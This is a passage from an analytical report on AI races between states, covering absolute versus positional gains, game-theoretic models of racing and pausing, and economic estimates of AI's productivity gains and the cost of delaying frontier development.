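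Miller (2025), in the blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, thinks the contrast between absolute and relative gains is misleading. In bargaining theory, he argues, anything important enough to fight over is divisible, and when two states divide it, more for one means less for the other, so all gains are relative in that sense. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India on their disputed border, which confirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962. India got less than it wanted, which Miller counts as a relative loss. He calls any later benefit from better relations a dividend, not an absolute gain from the division itself.

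Miller's objection is right about territory, or about a fixed stock of chips. It is less convincing about a new drug, which one country can use without leaving less for another. What he calls a dividend is much the same as an absolute gain. His objection also applies to negotiating an AI treaty, because the parties would have to settle which existing models stay in service and whose inspectors enter which data centres. A concession by one side on either point is an advantage to the other, even if the treaty as a whole spares both a disaster.

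### When wealth turns into power

The strongest objection to separating absolute from positional gains is that states can spend wealth on arms, so a productivity gain that looks absolute today may pay for a military advantage in ten years. Stafford and Trager (2022) note in *The IAEA Solution* that automation will affect economic growth and therefore the relative resources available to states.

Suppose two equal economies each spend 3 percent of output on their armed forces, and AI adds two percentage points a year to growth in only one of them. After ten years, that economy will be about 22 percent larger than it would have been without AI. It can then afford a military budget 22 percent larger than its rival's without spending a larger share of its output. This is a positional gain, but 97 percent of the extra income still goes to other things, which are worth having whatever the rival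 does.

If AI adds two points to growth in both economies, the ratio between their budgets does not change. Only a difference in gains changes the states' relative position. In Grieco's formula, *k* is high when money is easily turned into weapons, but *k* multiplies *V* − *W*, the difference between the two states' gains, which is zero when they gain equally. If two such states stop developing AI together, each loses *V*, however easily money turns into weapons. The distinction between absolute and positional gains still holds in this case because it separates two ways a gain can be valuable, and the same income can be valuable in both.

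Conversion changes the result when the gains are unequal. Suppose AI would add three points a year to growth in one country and one point in the other, perhaps because the first has more firms able to use it. If both stop, the first gives up a lead that would also have reached about 22 percent in ten years. It might count that as a positional loss even if the two countries' AI systems were equally good. If only one state renounces AI, the same effect makes its loss grow over time, because it first becomes relatively poorer and then relatively weaker. Conversion also gives a state reason to hesitate before sharing benefits with an adversary, which could spend some of the money on arms.

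The time that conversion takes also matters. Turning money into ships or missiles takes years, and other states can usually watch it happen. The slower-growing country could match its rival's budget by raising its own military spending from 3 to about 3.7 percent of output, which most governments would dislike but could afford. But an AI system that both writes commercial software and finds flaws in an enemy's networks needs no conversion. Separating absolute from positional gains is therefore least useful for deciding who may have unrestricted access to the most capable models, and more useful for medical results or income spread thinly across an economy.

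Both sides also bear the cost of arming. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, analyses a feedback loop in which a state that arms to deter its rival lowers the value to itself of the status quo, which makes the rival less secure and gives the rival reason to arm too. States can limit this competition only as far as what Fearon calls a "war constraint" allows, because neither can safely disarm to the point where the other would prefer to fight. Giving up frontier AI would not remove that constraint. States would still pay for other weapons, and AI-driven growth spent on matching a rival's arsenal would have added little to anyone's welfare.

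### Two terms in one payoff

Formal models of AI races include both absolute and positional gains, though seldom under those names. In the 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, competitors choose how much safety to sacrifice for a better chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a loser, where *e* is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The absolute part is 1 − *e*, which a competitor gets even if it loses, and the positional part is *e*. For two equal competitors, the expected payoff is the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by 1 − *e*/2. If *e* is zero, losing is as good as winning, so nobody has a reason to cut safety to finish first.

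A simpler payoff makes the division easier to see. Let a state's payoff be *m*ᵢ − ψ*m*ⱼ, where *m*ᵢ is its own AI capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and ψ, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the rival's capability hurts it. A little algebra turns this into

(1 − ψ)*m*ᵢ + ψ(*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ).

The first term is the absolute part, and the second is the positional part. If ψ is 0, the rival's capability does not matter, and if ψ is 1, only the difference matters.

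With ψ at 0.4 and each state able to add 100, the expression gives the same losses as the worked example, 60 for each state if both hold back and 100 for a state that holds back alone. A state gains one for one by adding to its own *m* whatever the value of ψ, but a higher ψ reduces each state's net gain when both add. The expression is Grieco's on a different scale, with ψ equal to *k*/(1 + *k*).

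Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how absolute and positional gains each affect the chance of restraint. Their model has two firms, though they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed from 0 to 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

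Until then, a firm's profit is exp(αx − βy), where x is its own capability, y is its rival's, and α is larger than β. As before, the exponent divides into an absolute part with weight α − β and a positional part with weight β.

Now suppose the firms are level with each other and with safety research. They can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by slowing to *g*, which avoids the danger. If both slow down, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for the positional part of the loss. Pacing can therefore last only if the risk from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is at least that high. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − *g*)α. If the risk exceeds this higher rate, a leader would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

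Between the two thresholds, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. This range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it comes entirely from the value of position. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Each firm gets 0.40 per unit of initial profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. But a leader that slows down against a committed racer gets only 0.340, so it races. If β were close to zero and α close to 1, the two thresholds would almost meet at 0.5, and a risk of 0.9 would rule out a permanent race.

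In the model, as *g* approaches zero, the firms must stop almost completely to stay safe, and the lower threshold approaches α − β, the whole absolute part. This agrees with the simpler arithmetic, in which states that stop together each lose their absolute gain. A danger big enough to justify slowing down may therefore be too small to justify stopping.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can hide new systems for a fixed time before deploying them. In the middle range of risk, firms can then sustain pacing only if that delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a cheater build up a lead before its rival responds. If the risk is above the higher threshold, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

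### How much winning is worth

The other models depend heavily on the size of the prize. Aarne and Petrie ask when two states that have agreed on rules for AI would keep to them. On their scale, cooperation is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. U(W) is the value of winning a race without a catastrophe, P(doom) the chance that a race ends in one, and P(W|D) the chance that the state which breaks the agreement first goes on to win. The agreement is stable if

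U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, a state has reason to cheat only if it expects to win with a probability above 0.74. If the other side discovers cheating quickly, the cheater's chance of winning stays near one half, well below that threshold. With U(W) at 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, only slightly above one half.

Aarne and Petrie base their range for U(W) on what states want. A state might value territory and resources in proportion to their amount. If it expects to control half of the world's resources under the agreement, winning could at most double its holdings, so U(W) is 2. If it expects to control a tenth, U(W) is 10. A state that mainly wants to keep its present holdings and relative position gains little by winning, so its U(W) is near 1. They consider 1.5 a reasonable balance between these views.

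This is a judgement about ambition, and nearly everything else in the calculation depends on it. At a P(doom) of 10 percent, a state with a U(W) of 1 would never cheat, while one with a U(W) of 10 would cheat for an 11 percent chance of winning. If cheating gave the second state even odds of winning, only a P(doom) above 80 percent would deter it. The 10 percent figure for catastrophe is somewhat better supported. Aarne and Petrie start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 percent, and assume that a race without coordination would be more dangerous.

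They admit it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. If defeat were worth 0.5 and the other values stayed at 1.5 and 0.1, the threshold would drop from 0.74 to 0.61. A milder defeat makes cheating more attractive because a state loses less if the attempt fails. Sharing benefits with the loser of a race could have the same effect, unless a state that breaks the agreement forfeits its share.

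The method of enforcement also affects the reward for cheating. When the parties only verify each other's conduct, both still have chips they could use immediately, so either can respond quickly to the other's breakout. Chips that block forbidden work are harder to misuse, but a state that found a way around the block would compete against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think its chance of winning could be higher than under verification alone.

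Roussel and colleagues study a pause using four variables:

- Δ, the capability gap between the leader and the laggard.
- *W*, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 and plays the same part as enmity in the 2016 model.
- *C*, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1.
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

A loser that avoids catastrophe receives 1 − *W*. A state that races gains speed but accepts a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The outcome of the model is a set of values that *C* must exceed before a state would rather pause. If the rival is pausing too, the value is

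*C* = *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1.

Here *s* is the safety of racing, 0.85, and *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much speed a racer gains. The letter *q* is the state's chance of losing when both behave alike, and e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. A similar formula covers the case where the rival races. With σ at 0.1 and a leader that has a 70 percent chance of winning, the formulas give these thresholds:

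| State and winner's advantage | *C* needed if the rival pauses | *C* needed if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, *W* = 1 | 0.55 | 4.9 |
| Laggard, *W* = 1 | 2.6 | 12.8 |
| Leader, *W* = 0.7 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| Laggard, *W* = 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

In the winner-takes-all case (*W* = 1), if the cost is below 2.6, the laggard races whatever the leader does, and the leader races in response. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. Between 2.6 and 4.9, in the world they call Trust, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but would race if it did not. Above 4.9, in Safe Harmony, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too. In their fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. With these values, Subversion can occur only if the leader's chance of winning is above about 79 percent.

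The thresholds fall as *W* falls. At *W* = 0, neither state would race if catastrophe had any positive cost, so position is the only reason to hurry in this model. Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty widens the range in which a pause is rational, because neither side can be confident that a sprint would succeed. They read expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that the perceived *C* is rising. These developments may show growing concern, but they do not show how governments weigh a catastrophe against supremacy, which is what *C* measures.

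A winner-takes-all prize is a strong assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the case for the United States or another state racing to artificial general intelligence presupposes that sole control of the technology would give a decisive strategic advantage. Without such an advantage, losing the race is much less frightening. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. A lead that lasts a few months and leaves the rival able to retaliate would fit a *W* well below 1.

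Even the risk of catastrophe may not deter a state from seeking a decisive advantage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a nuclear first strike can preserve the peace by waiting, so it must weigh the prize against the damage it would suffer if the strike failed. The greater that damage, the higher its threshold for attacking. In the paper's AI race, waiting does not prevent a catastrophe, because the rival carries on and may cause the same disaster. The threshold for deployment is therefore the same however severe the disaster would be.

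That conclusion depends on the rival carrying on. If restraint by one state leads the other to hold back too, it lowers the chance of disaster, and *D* counts again. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues for such joint restraint, which would reduce the risk while preserving relative positions. But it concedes that a state that expects to win might rationally prefer to race. The argument holds only if catastrophe is likely and severe enough to outweigh even a winner-takes-all prize, and governments take this into account when they decide.

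### How sharing technology affects a race

Giving technology to a laggard may reduce its grievance, but it also makes the laggard a stronger competitor. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states that gain knowledge over time and decide in each period whether to deploy a risky technology or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a shared disaster −1, so payoffs depend only on who wins and whether disaster occurs.

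A state that is very far behind has almost no chance of winning even if it cuts corners, so it holds back. Partial help may give it just enough capability for a gamble to make sense. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Greater openness could therefore draw a laggard into a race it had stayed out of. Stafford and colleagues warn that turning incapable laggards into capable ones could increase the risk dramatically.

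The effect of the laggard catching up fully depends on the level of enmity. When enmity is high and even the weaker technology works fairly well, a tie is safer than a gap, because the former laggard can compete using a version of the technology that it understands. When enmity is moderate, the laggard would have stayed out of the race while behind, so catching up makes a disaster more likely. If losing matters little enough, both states wait until the technology is safe, and the gap makes no difference. The most worrying transfer is therefore one that brings a hostile state within reach of winning but leaves it behind.

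Sharing safety research can also increase the risk of disaster. In one example with low enmity (*e* = 0.3), neither state deploys its most powerful version when each attempt carries a disaster risk just above 20 percent. If research cuts that risk to just below 17 percent, both deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Further safety improvements from that point reduce the overall chance. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that states should generally withhold safety research. Sharing it is more likely to reduce the danger in a more hostile race, where states would deploy anyway.

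*The IAEA Solution* reaches a more hopeful result with a different set of payoffs. In its model, research brings benefits in every period, and the first state to reach transformative AI wins a prize while the other suffers a loss. The leader offers to share some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the race. Both then benefit without duplicating each other's work, and fewer states deploy untested systems.

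Stafford and Trager find that a leader can persuade a laggard to stop racing by sharing knowledge, even where payments in money would fail. A leader that makes regular payments will eventually be so far ahead that it has no reason to continue them, and the laggard, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. A single large payment fails too, because the laggard can take the money and resume racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the bargain. The bargain can hold even if either side monitors the other imperfectly.

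A deal requires a suitable gap between the leader and the laggard. When the prize for coming first is large and everyday AI advances are valuable, a laggard that is too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. In some conditions, a laggard that is too close will not accept one. The two models differ over sharing mainly because Stafford and Trager attach a condition to it and their laggard has something to gain besides victory. An unconditional transfer to a state that cares only about winning lacks both safeguards.

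### What the models leave out

The models treat the absolute part very differently, and none of them makes "restraint" mean a complete and lasting end to frontier AI.

| Model | Absolute part | Positional part | What restraint means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | α − β | β | Both slow to the speed of safety research |
| Aarne and Petrie | Included in the 1 for cooperation | Winner gets U(W), loser 0 | Both follow agreed rules |
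| Roussel and colleagues | 1 − *W*, which the loser keeps | *W* | Both pause for safety, and one still wins |
| Stafford, Trager and Dafoe | None | *e* | Both wait until the technology is safer |
| Stafford and Trager | Benefits in each period | Prize for coming first, cost of coming second | The laggard stays out and receives technology |

These choices affect how easy restraint looks. Aarne and Petrie give cooperation a value of 1 whether the rules permit most AI research or almost none, so their model leaves out what a strict agreement would sacrifice. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe include no absolute gain, so a state that waits gives up only its chance to win early. Fudenberg and Koh come closest to measuring what the world would forgo, but the firms in their model keep advancing at the speed of safety research. The results therefore support slowing or delaying AI development more directly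 than they support a halt of several decades.

Verification can also weaken a state's position, which these payoffs omit. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that inspections may reveal military secrets along with evidence of compliance. The risk is greater when permitted uses are hard to tell from forbidden ones and when a state has built the technology deeply into its other systems. Both problems apply to AI, and they consider arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They are more optimistic about a treaty confined to superintelligence, because such a treaty would benefit states so much that they would accept a fairly high risk of exposing some secrets.

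Most of these models also treat a state as a single actor with settled aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American administration faces an election every four years and may put short-term political success ahead of the country's long-term interest. A lead in AI may bring a government prestige at home well before it brings any advantage abroad, and the government may lose that prestige immediately if it agrees to a treaty.

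The value of position is an assumption in each model. Grieco's *k*, enmity and U(W) are different ways of expressing that assumption, and the numbers attached to them are illustrative. A government can use the formulas to work out what follows from its own valuation of position, but it has to get that valuation from somewhere else.

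## Economic estimates of the absolute gains, and how much of them requires domestic development

The value of a lead is a matter of judgement, but economists have tried to calculate the absolute gain from AI. Their estimates mostly concern the use of AI systems, and a country can use a system it did not build.

### How economists build the estimates

Most estimates are the product of three quantities: how much AI improves a single task, what share of an economy's tasks it can help with, and how widely firms will adopt it. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) made such estimates for the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for the G20. They assumed a gain of 30 percent per task, a cautious average given that experiments had found gains from 14 percent in customer service to 56 percent in coding.

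Suppose AI raises productivity by 30 percent on the tasks it helps with, it can help with 40 percent of tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points in ten years. Productivity then rises by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 4.8 percent over the decade. Filippucci and colleagues multiply this by 1.5 because firms invest more as they become more productive, which gives a 7.2 percent gain in income, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. Halving any of the first three quantities halves the result.

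One study, using its own figures for each sector and a model of trade between countries, estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade, depending on the country. The United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top of this range. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom because they have more manufacturing and fewer of the services that AI helps most.

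*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), combines each country's exposure to AI with its preparedness (skills, institutions and digital infrastructure) and its access to chips, data and models. It finds that AI would raise world output by 1.3 percent after ten years if productivity grew slowly and by nearly 4 percent if it grew fast. For the United States, the figures are 1.9 and 5.6 percent. China ranks near the middle because it is well prepared but relies more on manufacturing.

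The best-known low estimate dates from 2024, when Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put the gain in US productivity at about 0.07 percentage points a year, partly because he expected complex tasks to be hard to automate. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) gives 0.6 points as the midpoint of the literature and about 1 point as the optimistic end. It reports that in studies of the United States, the share of tasks that AI will make more productive ranges from 5 to 15 percent. A saving of 14 percent on 5 percent of tasks produces a gain of 0.7 percent after ten years, roughly Acemoglu's result, while a saving of 30 percent on 15 percent of tasks produces a gain of 4.5 percent.

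| Estimate | What it measures | Points a year | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US productivity | 0.07 | 0.7% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | World output | 0.13 to 0.39 | 1.3 to 4% |
| Cerutti and colleagues | US output | 0.19 to 0.55 | 1.9 to 5.6% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, central scenario | Income per head in OECD countries | 0.1 to 0.95 | 1 to 9.9% |
| World Bank, midpoint of studies | Productivity | 0.6 | 6.2% |

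The rows measure somewhat different things, so they are only roughly comparable. Most of the more recent estimates are well above Acemoglu's. His main reason for caution has also weakened, since frontier systems now finish long software projects and prove theorems. The speed of adoption is still uncertain. According to the World Bank, less than a fifth of US firms use AI, and the early adopters that economists have studied may not be typical.

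### What has shown up so far

The gains that economists can already measure are much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 it had raised output by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the accompanying rise in share prices. Spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment.

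These figures measure the effect of spending on AI. They exclude any effect of AI on worker productivity, which Furman left out because the signs of it are "debatable and not large". In July he had offered a rough productivity estimate, which 冯 (2026) reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He thought AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. His best guess was that US labour productivity growth would rise from 1.5 to around 2.5 percent a year, not to the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

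Economists disagree about whether AI's effects already appear in US productivity statistics. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI in the upward revision of US data in early 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the apparent boom to the business cycle. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think the recent pickup in productivity is mostly due to causes that predate generative AI, although they expect large effects later. National statistics therefore do not yet confirm the projections for the coming decade, which rest on experiments with single tasks and on the history of other technologies.

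The construction boom matters to a government that is considering whether to stop. In Furman's simulation, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. He stresses that this is only one model. Even so, it suggests that the United States would lose less from the immediate drop in demand than from a decade of forgone productivity.

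### How much the developer's home state keeps

A country that develops frontier AI also earns the developers' profits, pays fewer fees to foreigners and collects more tax. These benefits would be large if developers kept most of the value they create. But the economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2 percent of the value of technological advances in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because competitors copied the advances and prices fell.

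If AI raised a country's output by 5 percent and foreign developers took 2 percent of the gain, the country would pay them 0.1 percent of its output. If they took 20 percent of the gain, it would pay 1 percent of its output, a significant amount, but would keep the other 4 percent.

AI developers may do better than the innovators Nordhaus studied. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an IMF note on a workshop of economists and AI experts, warns that economies of scale in computing and data could produce "winner-take-most" markets. Investors also seem to expect large profits. By Furman's count, seven firms have accounted for roughly 40 percent of the growth in US stock-market value since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

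Falling prices suggest the opposite. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using certain frontier models has fallen by more than 99 percent. Filippucci and colleagues assume that competition will keep passing the gains on to users over their ten-year horizon, but say that lasting monopolies would undermine this assumption. Open-weight models make such monopolies less likely, because a developer cannot charge much for a model when customers can run one nearly as good for the cost of the computing.

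The estimates also miss benefits to users that don't appear in output, such as free advice or time saved at home. *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* (Smith 2026) cites studies that found large gains to households from online shopping and good internet access. Most of this value also arises where the users live.

### Using AI and developing it

In Filippucci and colleagues' model, which leaves out the production of AI, all gains come from firms that use AI to make other goods and services. Countries differ mainly in how widely their firms do so, and wider adoption does not require a country to train a frontier model. If all OECD countries adopted AI as widely as the United States, even those that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, compared with about 0.1 at their own expected rates of adoption.

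The World Bank gives an example from the Philippines, which has no frontier developer. Customer-support agents there became 15 percent more productive on average when they had an AI assistant.

Earlier technologies followed a similar pattern. Filippucci and colleagues note that computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005, and much less in Europe. European firms could buy the same machines, but they were slower to reorganise around them, especially in services such as retail. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly that past industrial revolutions favoured the countries that spread general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, and not necessarily those that made the most advanced inventions. One of his cases is the rise of the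 United States in the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry but American industry was better at using new machinery.

Ding writes about the rise and fall of great powers, so his argument is also relevant to positional gains. If he is right, a government that concentrates on having the best model may be neglecting what would make it both richer and stronger. But his cases are about economic power built up over decades, so they are weaker evidence about a sudden advantage in cyber operations.

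A country that does not use AI would gain little through trade from other countries' use of it. Filippucci and colleagues simulated what would happen to each country if it alone did not use AI. Its imports would become cheaper, but its exporters would lose ground to more productive competitors. For the median OECD country, the two effects would almost cancel, leaving a gain of only 0.03 points a year. The United Kingdom, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports computer services, would lose about 0.2 points a year from reduced competitiveness, a quarter of what they stand to gain from AI in total.

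That quarter is not a purely absolute gain, because it depends on what other countries' firms can do. If nobody used AI, there would be no such loss to avoid. But it does not require being first. The British bank in this simulation only has to keep up with its competitors, which it can do with an American model.

Adoption figures suggest that many countries will find even this difficult. The World Bank reports that middle-income countries account for 40 percent of global ChatGPT use, but low-income countries for less than 1 percent. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, and in mid-2025 these countries had less than 0.1 percent of global data-centre capacity. About 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies involve work that AI could affect, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. *AI and the global productivity divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues)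 also projects smaller gains for poorer countries, because they have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services in which most of the gains occur. A frontier laboratory would not solve any of these problems for a poor country.

### What late access costs

A country that relies on foreign developers may get each advance late. Suppose AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, output is 5.1 percent higher than it would have been without AI. If access starts two years late, the country gets eight years of extra growth instead of ten. Its output is then 4.1 percent higher, about four fifths of the full gain.

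The two-year delay reduces the gain more when income is added up over the whole decade. The late country earns about 65 percent of the extra income that an early one does, because it earns none in the first two years and less in every later year. But two years is a long delay by current standards. The best open-weight models have recently lagged by about four months. With that delay, output after ten years is 4.9 percent higher, which is 97 percent of the early country's gain.

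Firms do not always use the models available to them. Carollo and colleagues cite a poll from March 2026 in which fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who used AI used open models. The share was similar among businesses, although services that let heavy users switch between models recorded large increases in open-model use. Americans can buy the best closed models, so their habits may not predict what firms would do in a country where those models were unavailable.

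In the worked example, a state that renounced frontier AI alone kept 80 percent of its absolute gain because its rival agreed to share it. The arithmetic of late access suggests that ordinary trade and open-weight models could supply about that much without any agreement. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) accept that markets may make benefit-sharing redundant, because software spreads more easily than physical technology, but they add that markets may deliver the benefits late or unevenly. Where markets do work, a state that renounces alone loses mostly positional gains.

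This holds only as long as the other state keeps developing AI and lets others use it. In one of the IMF scenarios, emerging and low-income economies have restricted access to AI, and the effect on US growth is more than three times the effect on growth in low-income countries. A government that depends on a rival's models also has to consider how easily the rival could cut it off, because that vulnerability gives the rival coercive leverage. How a country gets its absolute gains can therefore create a positional loss.

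If all frontier developers stop, there are no later advances to import, so the country that would have been four months behind loses the same advances as the country that would have been first.

### Science and medicine

Published science spreads more freely than access to a model does. Carollo and colleagues' examples of AI speeding up research include the use of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

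Once a developer publishes a proof found by its model, a mathematician in Nairobi or Shanghai can build on it as easily as one in San Francisco, even if the model is not public. The developer's home state may gain some prestige, but the knowledge is worth as much to any other country.

Medical discoveries cross borders too, but more slowly and at a price. The company that finds a new drug can patent it, and its home country earns the profits. Patients elsewhere get the drug once their own regulators approve it and someone pays for it. If one country alone stopped developing frontier AI, it would lose some patent income and might get new treatments later, but in most cases it would still get them. Its researchers could still use published results and whatever models were on sale.

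### The cost of a delay to people who are ill

If every developer stops for a time, the whole world waits longer for the benefits of later systems. A two-year delay is tolerable for an economy, because output is only about 1 percent lower than it would have been and people still get the new goods and services eventually. But someone who dies during the halt from a disease that a later system would have helped to cure does not benefit from the cure.

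About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If treatments found with later AI systems would prevent 1 percent of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 620,000 deaths that the treatments would have prevented. The 1 percent is only an illustration, as nobody knows the true figure.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case against a long delay. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, but here he considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and people went on dying only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today, they could expect about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Building it now, as opposed to never, increases life expectancy if

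(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the same formula would give a threshold of about 33 percent. That is still well above the 10 percent chance of extinction that Scher and colleagues think would justify a halt.

Bostrom also asks how long it is worth delaying advanced AI while researchers make it safer. Each year of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe but exposes everyone to another year's risk of dying from ordinary causes. In most of the cases he models, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk is extreme and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in his model is never to build the system. He favours developing the capability quickly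 and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they have the system to study.

People who care less about the distant future should accept a longer wait, unless they expect life after superintelligence to be much better than life now. People who are old or seriously ill should prefer an earlier date than people who are young and healthy. So should the very poor, because they have less to lose. A halt can therefore be reasonable for a country's population as a whole but bad for its hospital patients.

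Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he emphasises that other important factors would also affect the best overall date. A government that counted future generations would tolerate much less risk, because they would lose everything to extinction and little to a delay. Most governments probably care about both present and future people, without having stated how much weight they give each.

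The harm from a short halt also depends on what limits medical progress. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and reach patients around the world. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a two-year halt in frontier development may delay few cures. More trials, or better use of existing models in running them, might then save more lives than a better model would. If good ideas for treatments are scarce, as they seem to be for Alzheimer's disease, each year of halt is more likely to delay cures by a full year.

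### Systems more capable than today's

The productivity estimates mostly concern systems no better than those already in use. Filippucci and colleagues' slowest scenario, with gains of 0.03 to 0.4 points a year, counts only tasks that language models could speed up in 2023. Their faster scenarios assume broader capabilities, but the gain of 30 percent per task still comes from experiments with early models. Furman said in the Yicai interview that the economy uses only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity would keep rising even if the models never improved.

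A treaty that left existing models in service, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, would therefore preserve much of the gain in these estimates. States would give up whatever later systems would add, so a figure such as 0.6 points a year does not measure the loss from stopping development. Economists have described scenarios for that loss but have not estimated it.

The main difficulty is that the benefit may not grow in proportion to capability. In an economy where AI can do 20 percent of the work and people must do the rest, the people it freed could raise output by at most a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), even if AI did its part instantly and for free. If AI could do 90 percent of the work, output could rise up to tenfold. Barhoumi and colleagues similarly conclude that growth probably depends more on how many tasks AI can take over than on how much better it gets at each one. They list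 energy supply, work that requires a human body and slow-moving organisations among the likely bottlenecks.

AI can increasingly do AI research. If better systems speed up the search for still better ones, progress could accelerate, unless new ideas become harder to find or experiments take too long. Barhoumi and colleagues think either outcome is possible. The World Bank's most ambitious scenario assumes that productivity grows 2.7 percent a year, as it did in the fastest decade on record, compared with 0.8 percent in the baseline. Output after ten years would then be about a fifth higher than in the baseline, but the scenario takes its growth rate from the historical record rather than from an estimate of what AI can do.

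Acceleration would also increase the share of the gain that a country loses by being late. If AI adds a steady half point a year, a country two years behind has four fifths of the leader's gain after ten years. If the total gain doubled every year, the same country would always have only a quarter of the leader's gain. A state that expects slow progress can thus rely on foreign developers and lose little, while one that expects very fast progress has a reason to build its own systems even if it doesn't care about its rank.

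## What states' conduct shows about the positional gains

A lead in AI has no market price, but governments pay for one indirectly when they block chip sales, buy targeting software or fund their own models. These choices give some idea of what they expect to gain from their position relative to other states, although most of the choices have more than one explanation.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war on Iran

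The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, about ten times as many as it could have struck before the system existed.

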